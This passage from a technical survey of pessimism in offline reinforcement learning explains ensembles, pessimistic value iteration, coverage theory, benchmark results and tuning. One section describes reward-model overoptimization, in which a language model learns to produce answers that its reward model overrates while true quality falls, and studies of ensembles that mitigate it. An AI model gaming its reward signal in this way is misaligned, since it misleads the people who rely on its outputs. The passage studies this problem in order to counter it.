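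MSG gives each network a separate target and subtracts four or eight standard deviations. On the two large ant mazes, it scored 72.6 and 71.4 with 64 networks, and 46.8 and 58.2 with four. IQL had scored 39.6 and 47.5. Versions of MSG with shared targets, which differed by only two lines of code, failed completely in the mazes.

The results for the running robots were less clear. With four networks, the shared minimum did as well as MSG, but with 64 it became much worse on seven of 12 datasets. SAC-N's high scores show that shared targets do not always fail on these robots, even with hundreds of networks, and the theory implies only that they can fail. On narrow data, such as purely expert behaviour, MSG could require an additional CQL-style penalty, because the log had no bad actions from which the networks could learn what to avoid.

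An ensemble of 64 separate networks trained at about an eighth of the speed of a single network with 64 output layers, but the single network failed in the mazes with most of the settings tried.

### Errors that every network shares

Even with separate targets, all the networks learn from the same rows. Suppose network i's estimate is

Q_i = Q + b + e_i

where Q is the true value, b is an error common to all the networks and e_i is network i's own error. The spread depends only on the e_i. On average, the lowest of N estimates is Q + b − c_N σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the e_i, so a large b survives if σ is small.

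Suppose the drug that cures 70 per cent of patients happened to cure the first four. Every network learns a cure rate close to 1, so b is 0.3. If σ is 0.02, the lowest of 500 networks is only 0.06 below their average, and the estimate is still 0.24 too high. Training each network on a different random sample of the rows would not help, because every row is a cure. The confidence margin given earlier depends only on the number of patients, and for four patients it is 0.68, which is larger than the error. Networks trained on the trading desk's log, which contains no crashes, could agree just as closely.

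Networks of the same type may also extrapolate in the same way. On Hopper's expert data, 50 networks without EDAC's extra term scored 2.3, so they disagreed too little for the penalty to work.

A recent guarantee for learned simulators makes this dependence explicit. Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, evaluate each action by a weighted average over the k most pessimistic simulators in an ensemble. If the true dynamics are in the ensemble, the expected overestimate is at most a small term that depends on k. If they are missing with probability δ, the bound gains another term:

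2δγ²r_max d/(1 − γ)³

where d, between 0 and 1, measures how far the truth can be from the nearest of the chosen simulators. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and d = 1, this is 16.2 r_max, more than the highest return any policy could earn (10 r_max). Lin and colleagues argue that good data and a large pool of simulators make the condition easy to meet. More simulators would not help, however, if all of them learned the same mistake from the log.

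### Ensembles of reward models

Language-model training is another test case. Developers often collect human judgements of which of two answers is better and train a *reward model* to predict them. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model learns from a limited set of judgements, the language model can learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates. Researchers call it *overoptimization* when the predicted score keeps rising while the true quality falls.

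*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested ensembles in an artificial setting, where a much larger "gold" reward model replaced human judges. Several smaller reward models were trained on its judgements, and their scores were combined pessimistically. With best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the ensemble eliminated overoptimization and improved results by up to 70 per cent. With PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, ensembles usually did better than a single reward model, but they eliminated overoptimization only when combined with a suitable behaviour constraint, in this case a penalty for moving away from the original language model.

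The independence problem also appears here, because these reward models were fine-tuned from copies of the same pretrained model. This requires less computation but gives them a common starting point. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) cites a 2023 finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that ensembles work better when each member is pretrained separately with a different random seed. The 2024 paper instead uses one shared network with a separate final layer for each reward model to save computing power.

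Pretraining the reward models separately doesn't remove errors in the human judgements they all learn from. Suppose the judges tend to prefer confident answers, and five reward models score a confident wrong answer between 7.9 and 8.2 and a hesitant correct one between 6.9 and 7.1. Using the lowest score for each answer, 7.9 and 6.9, still ranks the wrong answer higher. An experiment with a gold model can't reveal this kind of error, because the gold model's scores are correct by definition.

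## What has been proved about pessimism

The spread of an ensemble gives no guarantee about how wrong a value might be. Theorists have worked out what pessimism achieves when the margin is reliable, meaning that with high probability no estimate is off by more than its margin. The argument takes a few lines for a single decision but needs more assumptions for sequences of decisions, and some of them are hard to meet.

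### One choice among 1,001 actions

In the earlier example, action A had a true average of 1 and was tried 10,000 times, while a thousand B actions each had a true average of 0 and were tried four times. A lost to the B action with the highest estimate, which averaged 1.62.

To rank the actions by lower confidence bounds, we need a margin that holds for all k actions at once. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, use

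√(2 ln(k/δ)/n)

for an action with n trials. The chance that a given action's estimate exceeds its true mean by more than this is at most δ/k, so the chance that it happens to any of the k actions is at most δ. The formula assumes that rewards are *1-subgaussian*, which means roughly that large deviations from the mean are no more common than under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The normal rewards in the example qualify, and so do any rewards between 0 and 1. Crash insurance that can lose 5,000 in a day does not.

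With k = 1,001 and δ = 0.05, ln(k/δ) is 9.90, which gives these bounds:

| | Trials | Estimate | Margin | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.045 | 0.96 |
| Best-looking B | 4 | 1.62 | 2.23 | −0.61 |

A now wins easily. A B action would need to average about 3.2 over its four trials to overtake it, which happens in about one log in ten million.

The same idea gives a general guarantee. Suppose every true mean lies within its margin of the estimate. The chosen action is then worth at least its lower bound, which is at least as high as the best action's lower bound. The best action's lower bound is at most twice its margin below its true value, so the loss is at most twice the best action's margin, or 0.09 here. The margins of the B actions do not appear in this bound, whereas in Buckman and colleagues' theorem the largest overestimate of any option could determine the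 loss. The number of B actions also has little effect, since a million of them would raise A's margin only from 0.045 to 0.058.

### Pessimistic value iteration

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) extended this argument to sequences of decisions. It covers episodes of H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and no discounting. Each step h has its own estimated Q-function, Q̂_h.

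Jin and colleagues start from the error at a single step. The true target for taking action a in state s is the average reward plus the average estimated value of the next state. Let ι_h(s,a) be this target minus its estimate Q̂_h(s,a), so a positive ι means an underestimate. They prove that the loss of the learned policy π̂ relative to the optimal policy π* is always the sum of three parts. The table applies this formula to the choice between A and the B actions.

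| Part of the loss | Formula | Choosing by estimate (picks B) | Choosing by lower bound (picks A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −Σ E_π̂[ι_h] | 1.62 | −0.045 |
| Intrinsic uncertainty | Σ E_π*[ι_h] | 0 | 0.045 |
| Optimization error | Σ E_π*[Q̂_h(s,π*) − Q̂_h(s,π̂)] | −0.62 | 0 |
| Total | | 1 | 0 |

The sums run over the H steps, and E_π is the average over the states and actions that policy π visits. Spurious correlation is the total overestimate along the learned policy's path, so named because the policy and the errors both come from the same log. This is the optimizer's curse again, because unbiased errors would average out to zero only if someone had fixed the policy before seeing the log.

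This can happen even when rewards are not random. *Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a society in which good deeds make a good end more likely but do not guarantee it. In a small sample, some people behave badly and still end well, so a robot that learns from the sample without allowing for uncertainty may learn to prefer bad behaviour.

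Jin and colleagues remove the spurious correlation with a penalty Γ_h(s,a). With probability at least 1 − ξ, the target estimated from the log must lie within Γ_h(s,a) of the true target, for every state, action and step at once. Their algorithm, *pessimistic value iteration* or PEVI, works backwards from the last step:

1. For each state and action, estimate the target from the log, using the value already computed for the next step.
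2. Subtract Γ.
3. If the result is below 0 or above the number of steps left, move it to the nearer limit.
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest result, and use that result as the state's value when moving back a step.

This example is a two-step version of the hospital problem, with new numbers. A feverish patient can have drug B, which ends treatment with an average reward of 0.8, or drug A, which gives no reward but always makes the patient stable. A stable patient can then stay for observation, with an average reward of 0.9, or have surgery, with an average reward of 0.2. Only one patient in the log had surgery, and that patient did well, with a reward of 1.

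| State and action | Estimated target | Γ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, observe | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Stable, surgery | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Feverish, drug A | 0 + 0.85 = 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Feverish, drug B | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.78 |

Without the penalty, the policy would give drug A and then operate, which is worth only 0.2. PEVI gives drug B, which is worth 0.1 less than the best plan, drug A followed by observation.

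Jin and colleagues prove that the loss is at most

2 Σ E_π*[Γ_h(s_h,a_h)]

which is twice the total penalty along the optimal policy's path. In the example this is 2 × (0.10 + 0.05) = 0.30. If more records of drug A and of observation reduced their penalties to 0.02 and 0.01, the bound would fall to 0.06 and PEVI would find the best plan. More records of surgery would not change the bound.

The proof uses the three-part formula. Suppose every penalty Γ is at least as large as the error in the estimated target. The estimate is then at most Γ above the true target, so it is never too high after PEVI subtracts Γ. It can be too low by at most 2Γ, with one Γ from the penalty and up to one more from the estimation error. Therefore 0 ≤ ι ≤ 2Γ for every state and action, and these bounds still hold after PEVI clips the estimates to the possible range. Since ι is never negative, the spurious correlation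 cannot add to the loss. The optimization error cannot add to it either, because the policy always takes the action with the highest resulting estimate. The loss is therefore at most the intrinsic uncertainty, which is at most the sum of 2Γ along the optimal path.

### How large the penalty has to be

The theorem works for any valid Γ, so the difficulty lies in finding one that is not too large. Jin and colleagues do this for *linear* problems, in which the average rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in d known features φ(s,a). Their penalty is

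Γ_h(s,a) = β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)

where Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over the logged rows for step h, plus the identity matrix. It is large when an action's features point in a direction that the log rarely contains. If each state and action has a feature of its own, the penalty reduces to β/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the log contains that state and action at that step. Online algorithms add the same quantity to their estimates as a bonus for exploring, so PEVI only has to reverse the sign.

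They also prove that no algorithm can do much better than PEVI. For any algorithm, there is a linear problem and a log for which the expected loss is at least a constant times the sum of √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) along the optimal path. PEVI's upper bound on the loss is larger than this by a factor of about β, which is proportional to dH up to a logarithmic factor.

The factor dH can be large, reaching 2,000 with 100 features and 20 steps. If each state and action has its own feature and transitions are deterministic, the bound on the loss is 80,000/√N, ignoring constants and logarithms, where N is the number of visits in the log to each state and action on the optimal path. No policy can earn more than 20, so the bound is informative only once N reaches about 16 million. Jin and colleagues show that using a separate part of the log for each step reduces β by a factor of about √d but leaves fewer rows for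 each step.

PEVI allows the logged actions to come from any source, even an adversary, as long as the recorded rewards and next states follow the true probabilities for the recorded state and action. The sepsis records may not meet this condition because of confounding.

### Covering one good policy

Older guarantees required the log to cover every policy that the algorithm might choose. Jiang and Xie measure coverage of a policy π by a coefficient C_π. For each state-action pair, they divide how often π visits the pair by how often it appears in the log, and C_π is the largest of these ratios. It equals 1 for the policy that produced the log and is infinite for a policy that visits a pair that never appears in the log.

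An algorithm that relies on ordinary value estimates can choose any policy whose value happens to be overestimated, so its guarantee depends on the largest C_π among all policies. Suppose each episode consists of 20 choices between two actions, and every sequence of choices leads to a different final state. There are about a million sequences, so in any log at least one of them makes up no more than a millionth of the episodes. The policy that follows that sequence has a C_π of at least a million.

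With pessimism, the guarantee depends only on the policy we compare with. If the best sequence makes up a tenth of the logged episodes, its coefficient is 10. For a given accuracy, these guarantees require a number of rows proportional to the coefficient, so the requirement falls by a factor of 100,000 or more. The log does not have to show which sequence is best, and the people who produced it may have done badly on average. If the log does not cover the best policy, the guarantee still holds for any other policy it does cover.

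The coefficient of the best policy also shows where a log falls between pure expert demonstrations and varied behaviour. It is 1 for pure expert demonstrations, where imitation is enough, and higher for varied behaviour, where the learner has to work out which decisions were good. Rashidinejad and others proved in 2021 that choosing by lower confidence bounds works well at both ends of this range. With N rows of nearly expert data the loss shrinks as 1/N, and otherwise at the usual rate of 1/√N. For 10,000 rows, ignoring constants, the loss is 0.0001 with nearly expert data and 0.01 otherwise.

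### Bellman-consistent pessimism

PEVI needs a valid penalty for every state-action pair, which is hard to obtain outside linear problems. One could instead estimate each policy's value and subtract a margin based on C_π, but C_π depends on which states the policy reaches, and this is unknown.

Jiang and Xie describe a way around the problem that Xie and others found in 2021, called *Bellman-consistent pessimism*. The learner starts with a set F of candidate Q-functions. For each policy, it keeps the candidates that nearly satisfy the Bellman equation on the logged rows and takes the lowest value that any of them gives the policy. It then chooses the policy with the highest of these lowest values.

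Suppose the log contains no surgery on stable patients. One candidate values surgery at 20 and another at −5, and both fit the log equally well, so surgery's lowest value is −5. Candidates that fit the rows for observation must all value observation at about 10. The policy therefore chooses observation, without anyone having to calculate a margin for surgery.

For rewards between 0 and r_max, the method's loss compared with any policy π in the set Π of policies considered is at most a constant times

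r_max/(1 − γ)² × √(C_π ln(|F||Π|/δ)/n)

where n is the number of rows and |F| and |Π| are the numbers of candidates and policies. In linear problems the method can work with less coverage than PEVI. Suppose an error in the Q-function makes half of the states on a policy's path look better and the other half look worse by the same amount. The policy's average value is still correct, so the log does not need to rule out such an error. PEVI adds up a penalty for each state, and penalties cannot cancel.

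Random outcomes make it harder to test whether a candidate satisfies the Bellman equation. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state where the patient earns 0 or one where the patient earns 10, with no other reward and no discounting. The correct values are 5 for the action and 0 and 10 for the two states. A wrong candidate assigns them 5, 2.5 and 7.5.

| Average squared error on the log | Correct candidate | Wrong candidate |
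|---|---|---|
| First step | 25 | 6.25 |
| Second step | 0 | 6.25 |
| Both steps | 12.5 | 6.25 |

The wrong candidate appears to fit better because its values for the two states are closer together, so chance affects its targets less. More data would not change this. The method corrects for it by subtracting from each candidate's error the lowest squared error that any function in F achieves on the same targets. The correct candidate's error then falls to 0 and the wrong one's to 3.125.

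The correction works only if F contains the functions needed to predict those targets. This condition, called *Bellman completeness*, requires that applying the Bellman update to any function in F gives another function in F. Adding functions to F can destroy completeness, because F must also contain the Bellman update of each new function, whereas in ordinary regression adding functions never makes the best fit worse. The theorem requires completeness only for the policy we compare with, but F must also contain the correct Q-function of every policy considered.

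Searching through all policies is rarely feasible, so Xie and others also proposed an algorithm that repeats two steps. It finds the most pessimistic Q-function that fits the log for the current policy, then shifts the policy gradually towards actions with high values under this Q-function. The shift has to be gradual because each new policy has a different most pessimistic Q-function. In each episode, the final policy follows a single policy chosen at random from all the rounds.

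### When coverage is not enough

Without completeness, coverage is not enough even if F contains the correct Q-function, a condition known as *realizability*. Chen and Jiang conjectured this in 2019, and Foster and others proved it in 2021, as Jiang and Xie recount. Even when C_π is small and F contains the correct Q-function, the number of rows needed to estimate a policy's value can grow with the number of states, which is practically unlimited in large problems. Pessimism cannot help, because the difficulty remains even when the log covers the policy well.

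This also makes tuning difficult. Suppose two training runs produce different Q-functions, and we know that one of them is exactly right. The standard methods still can't identify it without further functions for the correction. Jiang and Xie describe a method that can, but it requires a stronger and more complicated form of coverage. A hospital that can't run its policies in a simulator faces this problem whenever it chooses a network size or a training setting.

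The rewards in the log matter too. Hospital records may show only whether a patient recovered, and not which decisions helped. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study logs that give a single score for each episode. They assume that the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. If the score is on average the sum of these rewards, a pessimistic algorithm has a loss of at most about

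H²√(C/n)

where n is now the number of episodes and C is the coverage coefficient of the best policy, taken step by step. They prove that no algorithm can improve on the dependence on H and n. Doubling the length of the episodes therefore multiplies the number of episodes required by 16. Comparisons between pairs of episodes, such as a person's judgement of which went better, give a similar guarantee.

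Learning can require far more data when an episode counts as a success only if every step succeeds. Ren and Xie prove that the number of episodes any algorithm needs can then grow as 2^H, even with good coverage and deterministic transitions. For example, suppose each of 20 steps has one right action and one wrong one, and the logged actions were chosen by coin flips. Each right action appears in half of the episodes, so the coverage coefficient is only 2. But all 20 actions are right in only about one episode in a million, so a log of ten thousand episodes will almost certainly contain only failures.

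### The gap between theorems and neural networks

The theory is most complete for small problems, where the states and actions fit in a table. Steier (2025) reports in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that researchers have settled how much data the best model-based offline methods need in this setting. Existing guarantees mostly assume that the function class contains the right function. Steier lists the case where it does not as an open problem, and researchers still poorly understand how approximation error, sampling error and poor coverage combine in that case.

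None of the neural network methods described earlier has the full guarantee of either PEVI or Bellman-consistent pessimism, for reasons Jiang and Xie explain. A network can easily replace PEVI's linear regression, but networks have no penalty formula comparable to the one for linear regression. A common workaround treats the network's last layer as if it were a fixed set of features, which loses the guarantee. Bellman-consistent pessimism requires minimizing over one function while maximizing over another, which is hard to tune with neural networks. The existing implementation uses ordinary bootstrapped updates for its value estimates, which also breaks the guarantee.

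Deng and colleagues try to approximate PEVI with an ensemble. They subtract a multiple of the networks' standard deviation from each target, and add a penalty on the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one, which fades to zero during training. The distance penalty keeps the policy near the data early in training, when the networks' disagreement predicts their errors poorly. They reported the best scores of the time on D4RL, with training about three times as fast as the previous best method. They also proved that an idealized version converges to the optimal policy, but the ensemble's standard deviation is not guaranteed to be large enough to cover the networks' errors.

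### Why pessimism is not always the best rule

Xiao and colleagues dispute that pessimism is the best approach, a conclusion that Jin and colleagues' lower bound might suggest. They study the simplest setting, a single choice among k actions. They assume 1-subgaussian rewards with means between 0 and 1 and hold the number of trials of each action fixed.

Consider three rules. A pessimistic rule picks the action with the highest lower bound, a greedy rule picks the one with the highest estimate, and an optimistic rule picks the one with the highest upper bound, which is the estimate plus the margin. Suppose there are only two actions, a good one with a true mean of 1 and a bad one with a true mean of 0. With normal rewards and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.36 for four trials and 0.03 for 10,000. These are the chances of picking the bad action:

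| Rule | Good action has 10,000 trials, bad has 4 | Good action has 4 trials, bad has 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Under 0.001% | 75% |
| Greedy | 2% | 2% |
| Optimistic | 75% | Under 0.001% |

Pessimism does badly when the log happens to neglect the good action, and optimism does equally badly in the opposite case.

Xiao and colleagues formalize this symmetry in a theorem about worst cases. A rule is *minimax optimal* if its worst expected loss over all environments is within a constant factor of the lowest any rule can achieve. They show that no rule can guarantee an expected loss below a constant times 1/√n_min, where n_min is the number of trials of the least-tried action. With margins of the right size, all three rules and every rule in between match this bound up to a logarithmic factor. Worst-case loss is therefore not a reason to prefer pessimism.

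A stricter standard compares a rule in each environment with the best result that any minimax-optimal rule achieves there. Some online algorithms meet a standard of this kind as the amount of data grows, but Xiao and colleagues prove that no offline rule can. For any rule, there is an environment in which its loss exceeds the best minimax-optimal rule's loss by a factor that grows exponentially with √n_min. The proof uses a pair of mirror-image environments like those in the table. A rule that favours one action does extremely well in the first environment, and a rule that favours the other action does extremely well in the second, but no single rule can match both.

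This does not contradict Jin and colleagues' result, because they measure the loss relative to the uncertainty along the optimal policy's path. By their measure, a large loss is acceptable when the log contains little information about the best action. Xiao and colleagues make this standard precise by dividing each rule's loss by the error that a good statistician who knew which action was best would make in estimating its value.

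When the good action has only four trials, the average error of its estimate is about 0.4, and the pessimistic rule's expected loss of 0.75 is about twice that. When the good action has 10,000 trials, the average error is 0.008, and the optimistic rule's loss of 0.75 is about 94 times as large. This ratio of loss to error grows without limit as the good action gets more trials. Xiao and colleagues prove that the pessimistic rule's ratio is never more than a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the total number of trials, and that the greedy and optimistic rules have no such limit. Whether this favours pessimism depends on whether one accepts judging a loss relative to the estimation error. That standard might not suit a hospital that has barely tried the best drug, because its loss can be large even when the ratio is small.

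Their other reason for favouring pessimism is that the cases that suit it are more common. Suppose m of the k actions have unlimited data and the others have one trial each, and that chance alone decides which actions are the well-tested ones. A pessimistic rule does well if at least one good action is among the m. An optimistic rule needs data on the bad actions, so that it can rule them out. Comparing upper bounds on the losses, Xiao and colleagues show that pessimism has the lower bound with probability at least

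1 − m!(k − m)!/k!

The only exception is when the well-tested actions are exactly the m worst. The probability of avoiding this case is a half with two actions and m = 1, as in the table, and 99.6 per cent with ten actions and m = 5.

Since upper bounds can be loose, they also ran simulations. With 100 actions, pessimism did best when the log concentrated on the best action or the tenth best, and optimism did best when the log rarely included the best actions. The share of randomly generated problems on which pessimism beat both other rules quickly approached 1 as the number of actions grew. In real logs, competent decision-makers choose good actions more often than chance, which helps pessimism further. But pessimism fails on logs from a profession that has avoided an effective treatment out of habit.

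Jiang and Xie point out that pessimism maximizes the worst-case return, which is not the same as minimizing the worst-case regret. Suppose the data are consistent with a cure rate of 50 to 60 per cent for drug C and 30 to 100 per cent for drug D. A pessimistic algorithm chooses C, which cures at least 50 per cent of patients. An algorithm that minimizes worst-case regret chooses D, because D can be at most 30 points worse than C, while C could be 50 points worse than D. Jiang and Xie recommend judging each algorithm by the measure it is designed for, and they cite a reply to Xiao and colleagues that makes a similar argument. A third possibility is to maximize the worst-case improvement over a reference policy, such as the physicians' current practice. The learned policy is then never worse than the reference, provided that the true environment is among those the algorithm considers.

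## What pessimism costs

A hospital that chooses drug C for its better worst case will never find out whether drug D cures 90 per cent of patients, because nobody receives D. Pessimism also needs a penalty of the right strength, which is hard to choose from a log alone. Finally, pessimism can disrupt further learning once the policy is in use.

### Improvements that nobody tries

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the missed improvement with a two-armed slot machine. One arm has a 50% chance of paying 1, and the log contains pulls of that arm only. The policy then gets 100 pulls. In an ensemble of reward models trained on this log, predictions differed about ten times as much for the unseen arm as for the known one. With a large enough penalty on these differences, the policy therefore pulls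 the known arm every time, whatever the other arm pays. Xiao and colleagues had already found the same weakness when a policy makes only one choice.

The alternative that Ni and colleagues favour is Bayesian. It assigns a probability to each environment that fits the log. If J(π,m) is the return of policy π in environment m, the two approaches solve different problems:

- Pessimistic: max over π of [min over m of J(π,m)]
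- Bayesian: max over π of [average over m of J(π,m)]

The Bayesian policy also has a memory of what has happened since deployment, so it can try the unseen arm and drop it if the rewards are poor. A simple rule of this kind is to pull the unseen arm ten times and stay with it if it gives a reward at least six times. If the arm gives a reward 90 per cent of the time, the rule earns about 90 over the 100 pulls, compared with 50 for the pessimistic policy. If the arm gives a reward 10 per cent of the time, the rule earns about 46. Ni and colleagues' trained agent likewise lost a little when the unseen arm was worse and gained a lot when it was better.

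But the agent can learn about the unseen arm only by pulling it, which is dangerous if one pull can be ruinous. Suppose that every payout rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Even an agent that knew the rate in advance would earn only 62.5 on average, 12.5 more than from the known arm. A 2 per cent chance of losing 1,000 on the first pull is an average loss of 20, which outweighs that gain, so a Bayesian agent that allowed for it would leave the arm alone. However, the log contains no such loss, so an ensemble trained on it is unlikely to predict one, and the designers would have to add the possibility themselves. For safety-critical uses, Ni and colleagues suggest bringing back the uncertainty penalty.

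### Long rollouts in place of a penalty

For larger problems, Ni and colleagues built NEUBAY, which trains 100 simulators on the log and treats them as equally likely. The policy practises in simulated stretches of experience called *rollouts*, each of which uses a single simulator throughout. Since NEUBAY has no penalty for unfamiliar actions, it needs another way to limit overestimation, and it does this with the length of its rollouts. After a rollout of H steps, the target for the first action is

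r₀ + γr₁ + ⋯ + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) + γ^H Q(s_H,a_H)

The simulated rewards tend to have less bias than the Q-value at the end, which carries the extrapolation error. A longer rollout gives that Q-value less weight. With γ = 0.99:

| Rollout length | Weight on the final Q-value | Error in the target if that Q-value is 100 too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.99 | 99 |
| 5 steps | 0.95 | 95 |
| 64 steps | 0.53 | 53 |
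| 512 steps | 0.006 | 0.6 |

The difference grows as bootstrapping repeats. After a second update of the same kind, the initial error of 100 shrinks to 98 with one-step rollouts and to 28 with 64-step rollouts.

Most methods with learned simulators keep rollouts short because small prediction errors accumulate. NEUBAY instead ends a rollout when the simulators' predictions differ more than they do for any row in the log. MOReL also stops at such points but imposes a heavy penalty, whereas NEUBAY uses the Q-value. Layer normalization inside the simulators limits how far a predicted state can move in one step. Without it, predictions in one test diverged after about ten steps.

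In nearly all the tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the upper quartile of rollout lengths was between 64 and 512 steps. Ni and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that stopped rollouts at the 90th percentile of disagreement in the logged data. Under this rule, the average score on D4RL's running-robot tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and the failed runs had severely inflated value estimates.

They tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets and compared it with many pessimistic methods:

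| Average normalized score | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic method with a learned simulator |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL running robots (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL running robots (9 datasets) | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| D4RL robotic hand (6 datasets) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| D4RL ant mazes (6 datasets) | 28.8 | 64.9 |

Ni and colleagues describe NEUBAY as on par with the leading pessimistic methods, which is fair for D4RL's running-robot tasks but not for the mazes. NEUBAY achieved the best average score so far on seven datasets, and three of those gains were statistically significant.

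NEUBAY's performance depended heavily on the kind of data. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and on 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. Pessimism therefore seems the better choice when a dataset contains competent behaviour with little variety. The effects of adding a penalty to NEUBAY are consistent with this. A penalty raised the score on Hopper's medium dataset from 54.2 to 105.8, while heavy penalties made results significantly worse on six of eight low-quality datasets.

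Learning after deployment added little to NEUBAY's scores on the running robots. Removing the memory that this learning depends on lowered the score from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL's robots and raised it slightly on NeoRL's. In the mazes, however, memory was essential.

### Tuning without trials

The best penalty for one dataset can be harmful on another. The three datasets on which a penalty helped NEUBAY most each needed a different strength, and MCQ needed a different λ for each dataset. Ni and colleagues chose two other settings for each dataset by running the finished policies in the true environment, which they note is common practice. *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) warns that scores obtained this way can be too optimistic for practical use, and uses the same settings for all datasets of one type.

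A hospital might test at most a few candidate policies on a small number of patients. To simulate this kind of limited tuning, Jackson and colleagues trained 20 policies for each algorithm, with settings drawn at random from the ranges in the original papers. A tuner received eight of these policies, ran them one episode at a time and picked the one that seemed best. ReBRAC ranked first for at least one number of trial episodes on five of the nine datasets, and IQL did so on four. Both algorithms keep the policy close to recorded actions.

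The methods that penalize a learned simulator did much worse. Outside the running-robot tasks, MOPO, MOReL and a related method called COMBO never ranked above sixth of ten and never beat plain imitation, no matter how many trials the tuner had. Part of the problem was how they trained their policies. When Jackson and colleagues combined MOPO's simulator with ReBRAC's policy training, the result beat the older simulator methods on six of the nine datasets. Jackson's group left CQL out of their unified framework because they judged that it performed too poorly to justify its complexity.

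More thorough tuning can also reverse a ranking of algorithms. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, IQL overtook BCQ across 49 datasets after tuning. Different selections of datasets gave conflicting rankings too.

Newer benchmarks have not produced a clear winner either. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) includes 85 datasets for policies that must reach any goal they are given, and 410 fixed-goal tasks for ordinary offline reinforcement learning. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) uses 50 of these fixed-goal tasks as its standard test set. Park and colleagues tuned six goal-reaching methods about equally, and no method was best in every category.

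One OGBench maze tests whether a method treats lucky outcomes as the result of good decisions. It contains holes that send the robot to one of three exits at random, and one exit is a dead end. HIQL estimates the values of states but not of actions. It reached the goal in 91 per cent of episodes in an ordinary ant maze of the same size, but in only 42 per cent here. The success rate of CRL, which learns from what followed each action in the recorded episodes, fell less, from 83 to 53 per cent. HIQL's weakness comes from how it handles chance, so a penalty for thin data would not remove it.

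Tuning also affects OGBench scores. *Guided Flow Policy* (2025) re-tested ReBRAC and FQL, a newer method, with a larger discount factor. On the large ant maze, ReBRAC's score rose from 81 to 95.9 and FQL's from 79 to 88.1. The gap between them grew from 2 points to about 8 because of the discount factor, which every reinforcement learning algorithm has, whether or not it is pessimistic.

### What now limits performance

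Most of the methods described so far try to improve the value estimates. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) examined two other possible weak points: how an algorithm turns its values into a policy, and how well the policy performs in states that are not in the log. To separate the effect of the first from that of value learning, they trained value functions and policies on different amounts of data, in more than 15,000 runs.

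How the policy was derived often mattered more than how the values were learned. IQL's weighted imitation of recorded actions did worse than a rule like TD3+BC's, which searches for high-value actions and penalizes distance from the recorded ones. The TD3+BC-style rule was better or about equal in 15 of 16 settings. With the same method of learning values, IQL's rule scored 99 on exploratory data from a walking robot, and the TD3+BC-style rule scored 191.

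Weighted imitation can only blend recorded actions, while the other rule can move a little beyond them. Weighted imitation can also depend on very few rows, because with exponential weights, a row with weight e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight e².

To study unfamiliar states, Park and colleagues took policies trained offline on six D4RL tasks, continued training them online, and measured how far each policy's actions were from an expert's. In many tasks, the extra training reduced the error only on states that the policy itself reached and left the error on logged states unchanged. The offline policies had apparently already learned most of what they could about states like those in the log. They made their remaining mistakes after leaving those states, and a penalty on unfamiliar actions does little to prevent such mistakes.

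When Park and colleagues broadened the data by adding noise to the expert that collected it, the learned policies generally improved, even though the recorded actions were worse.

All the value-learning methods in the study avoid evaluating unrecorded actions, and all the rules for deriving a policy keep it near the data, so these results do not show that pessimism is unnecessary. The study suggests that once an algorithm has such protection, improving its value estimates is often not the most useful next step.

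### Learning after deployment

Many developers want to train a policy offline and then let it continue learning online. *Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) found that a policy trained with CQL often gets worse when online learning begins, and then takes many trials to recover what it had learned.

This happens because CQL's values can be far too low. Suppose CQL values observing a stable patient at 2, when the true value is 10. It may still rank the actions correctly, so the policy chooses observation. During online training, the hospital tries a new treatment whose true value is 4, and the estimate for that treatment rises to 4. This is higher than the estimate for observation, so the policy switches to the new treatment until further data correct observation's value. In a robot task that Nakamoto and colleagues examined, performance recovered over the same period that the values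 returned to a realistic scale.

They therefore require the values to be *calibrated*. The learned policy's average Q-value in each logged state must be no lower than V^μ(s), the true value of a reference policy μ. In practice, μ is the behaviour policy, and the recorded returns provide an estimate of V^μ without bootstrapping. Cal-QL changes one line of CQL, replacing Q(s,a) in the push-down term with

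max(Q(s,a), V^μ(s))

Once Q(s,a) falls below V^μ(s), this maximum no longer depends on Q, so the term stops lowering Q. The aim is to keep the estimate below the learned policy's true value but no lower than the value of the recorded behaviour. MCQ's floor is higher, near the value of the best recorded action. In the hospital example, V^μ for a stable patient is 7, the average value of the recorded actions. Observation now keeps a value of at least 7, and a treatment worth 4 can't rank above it.

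Nakamoto and colleagues explain the trade-off by splitting the loss in each round of online learning into two parts:

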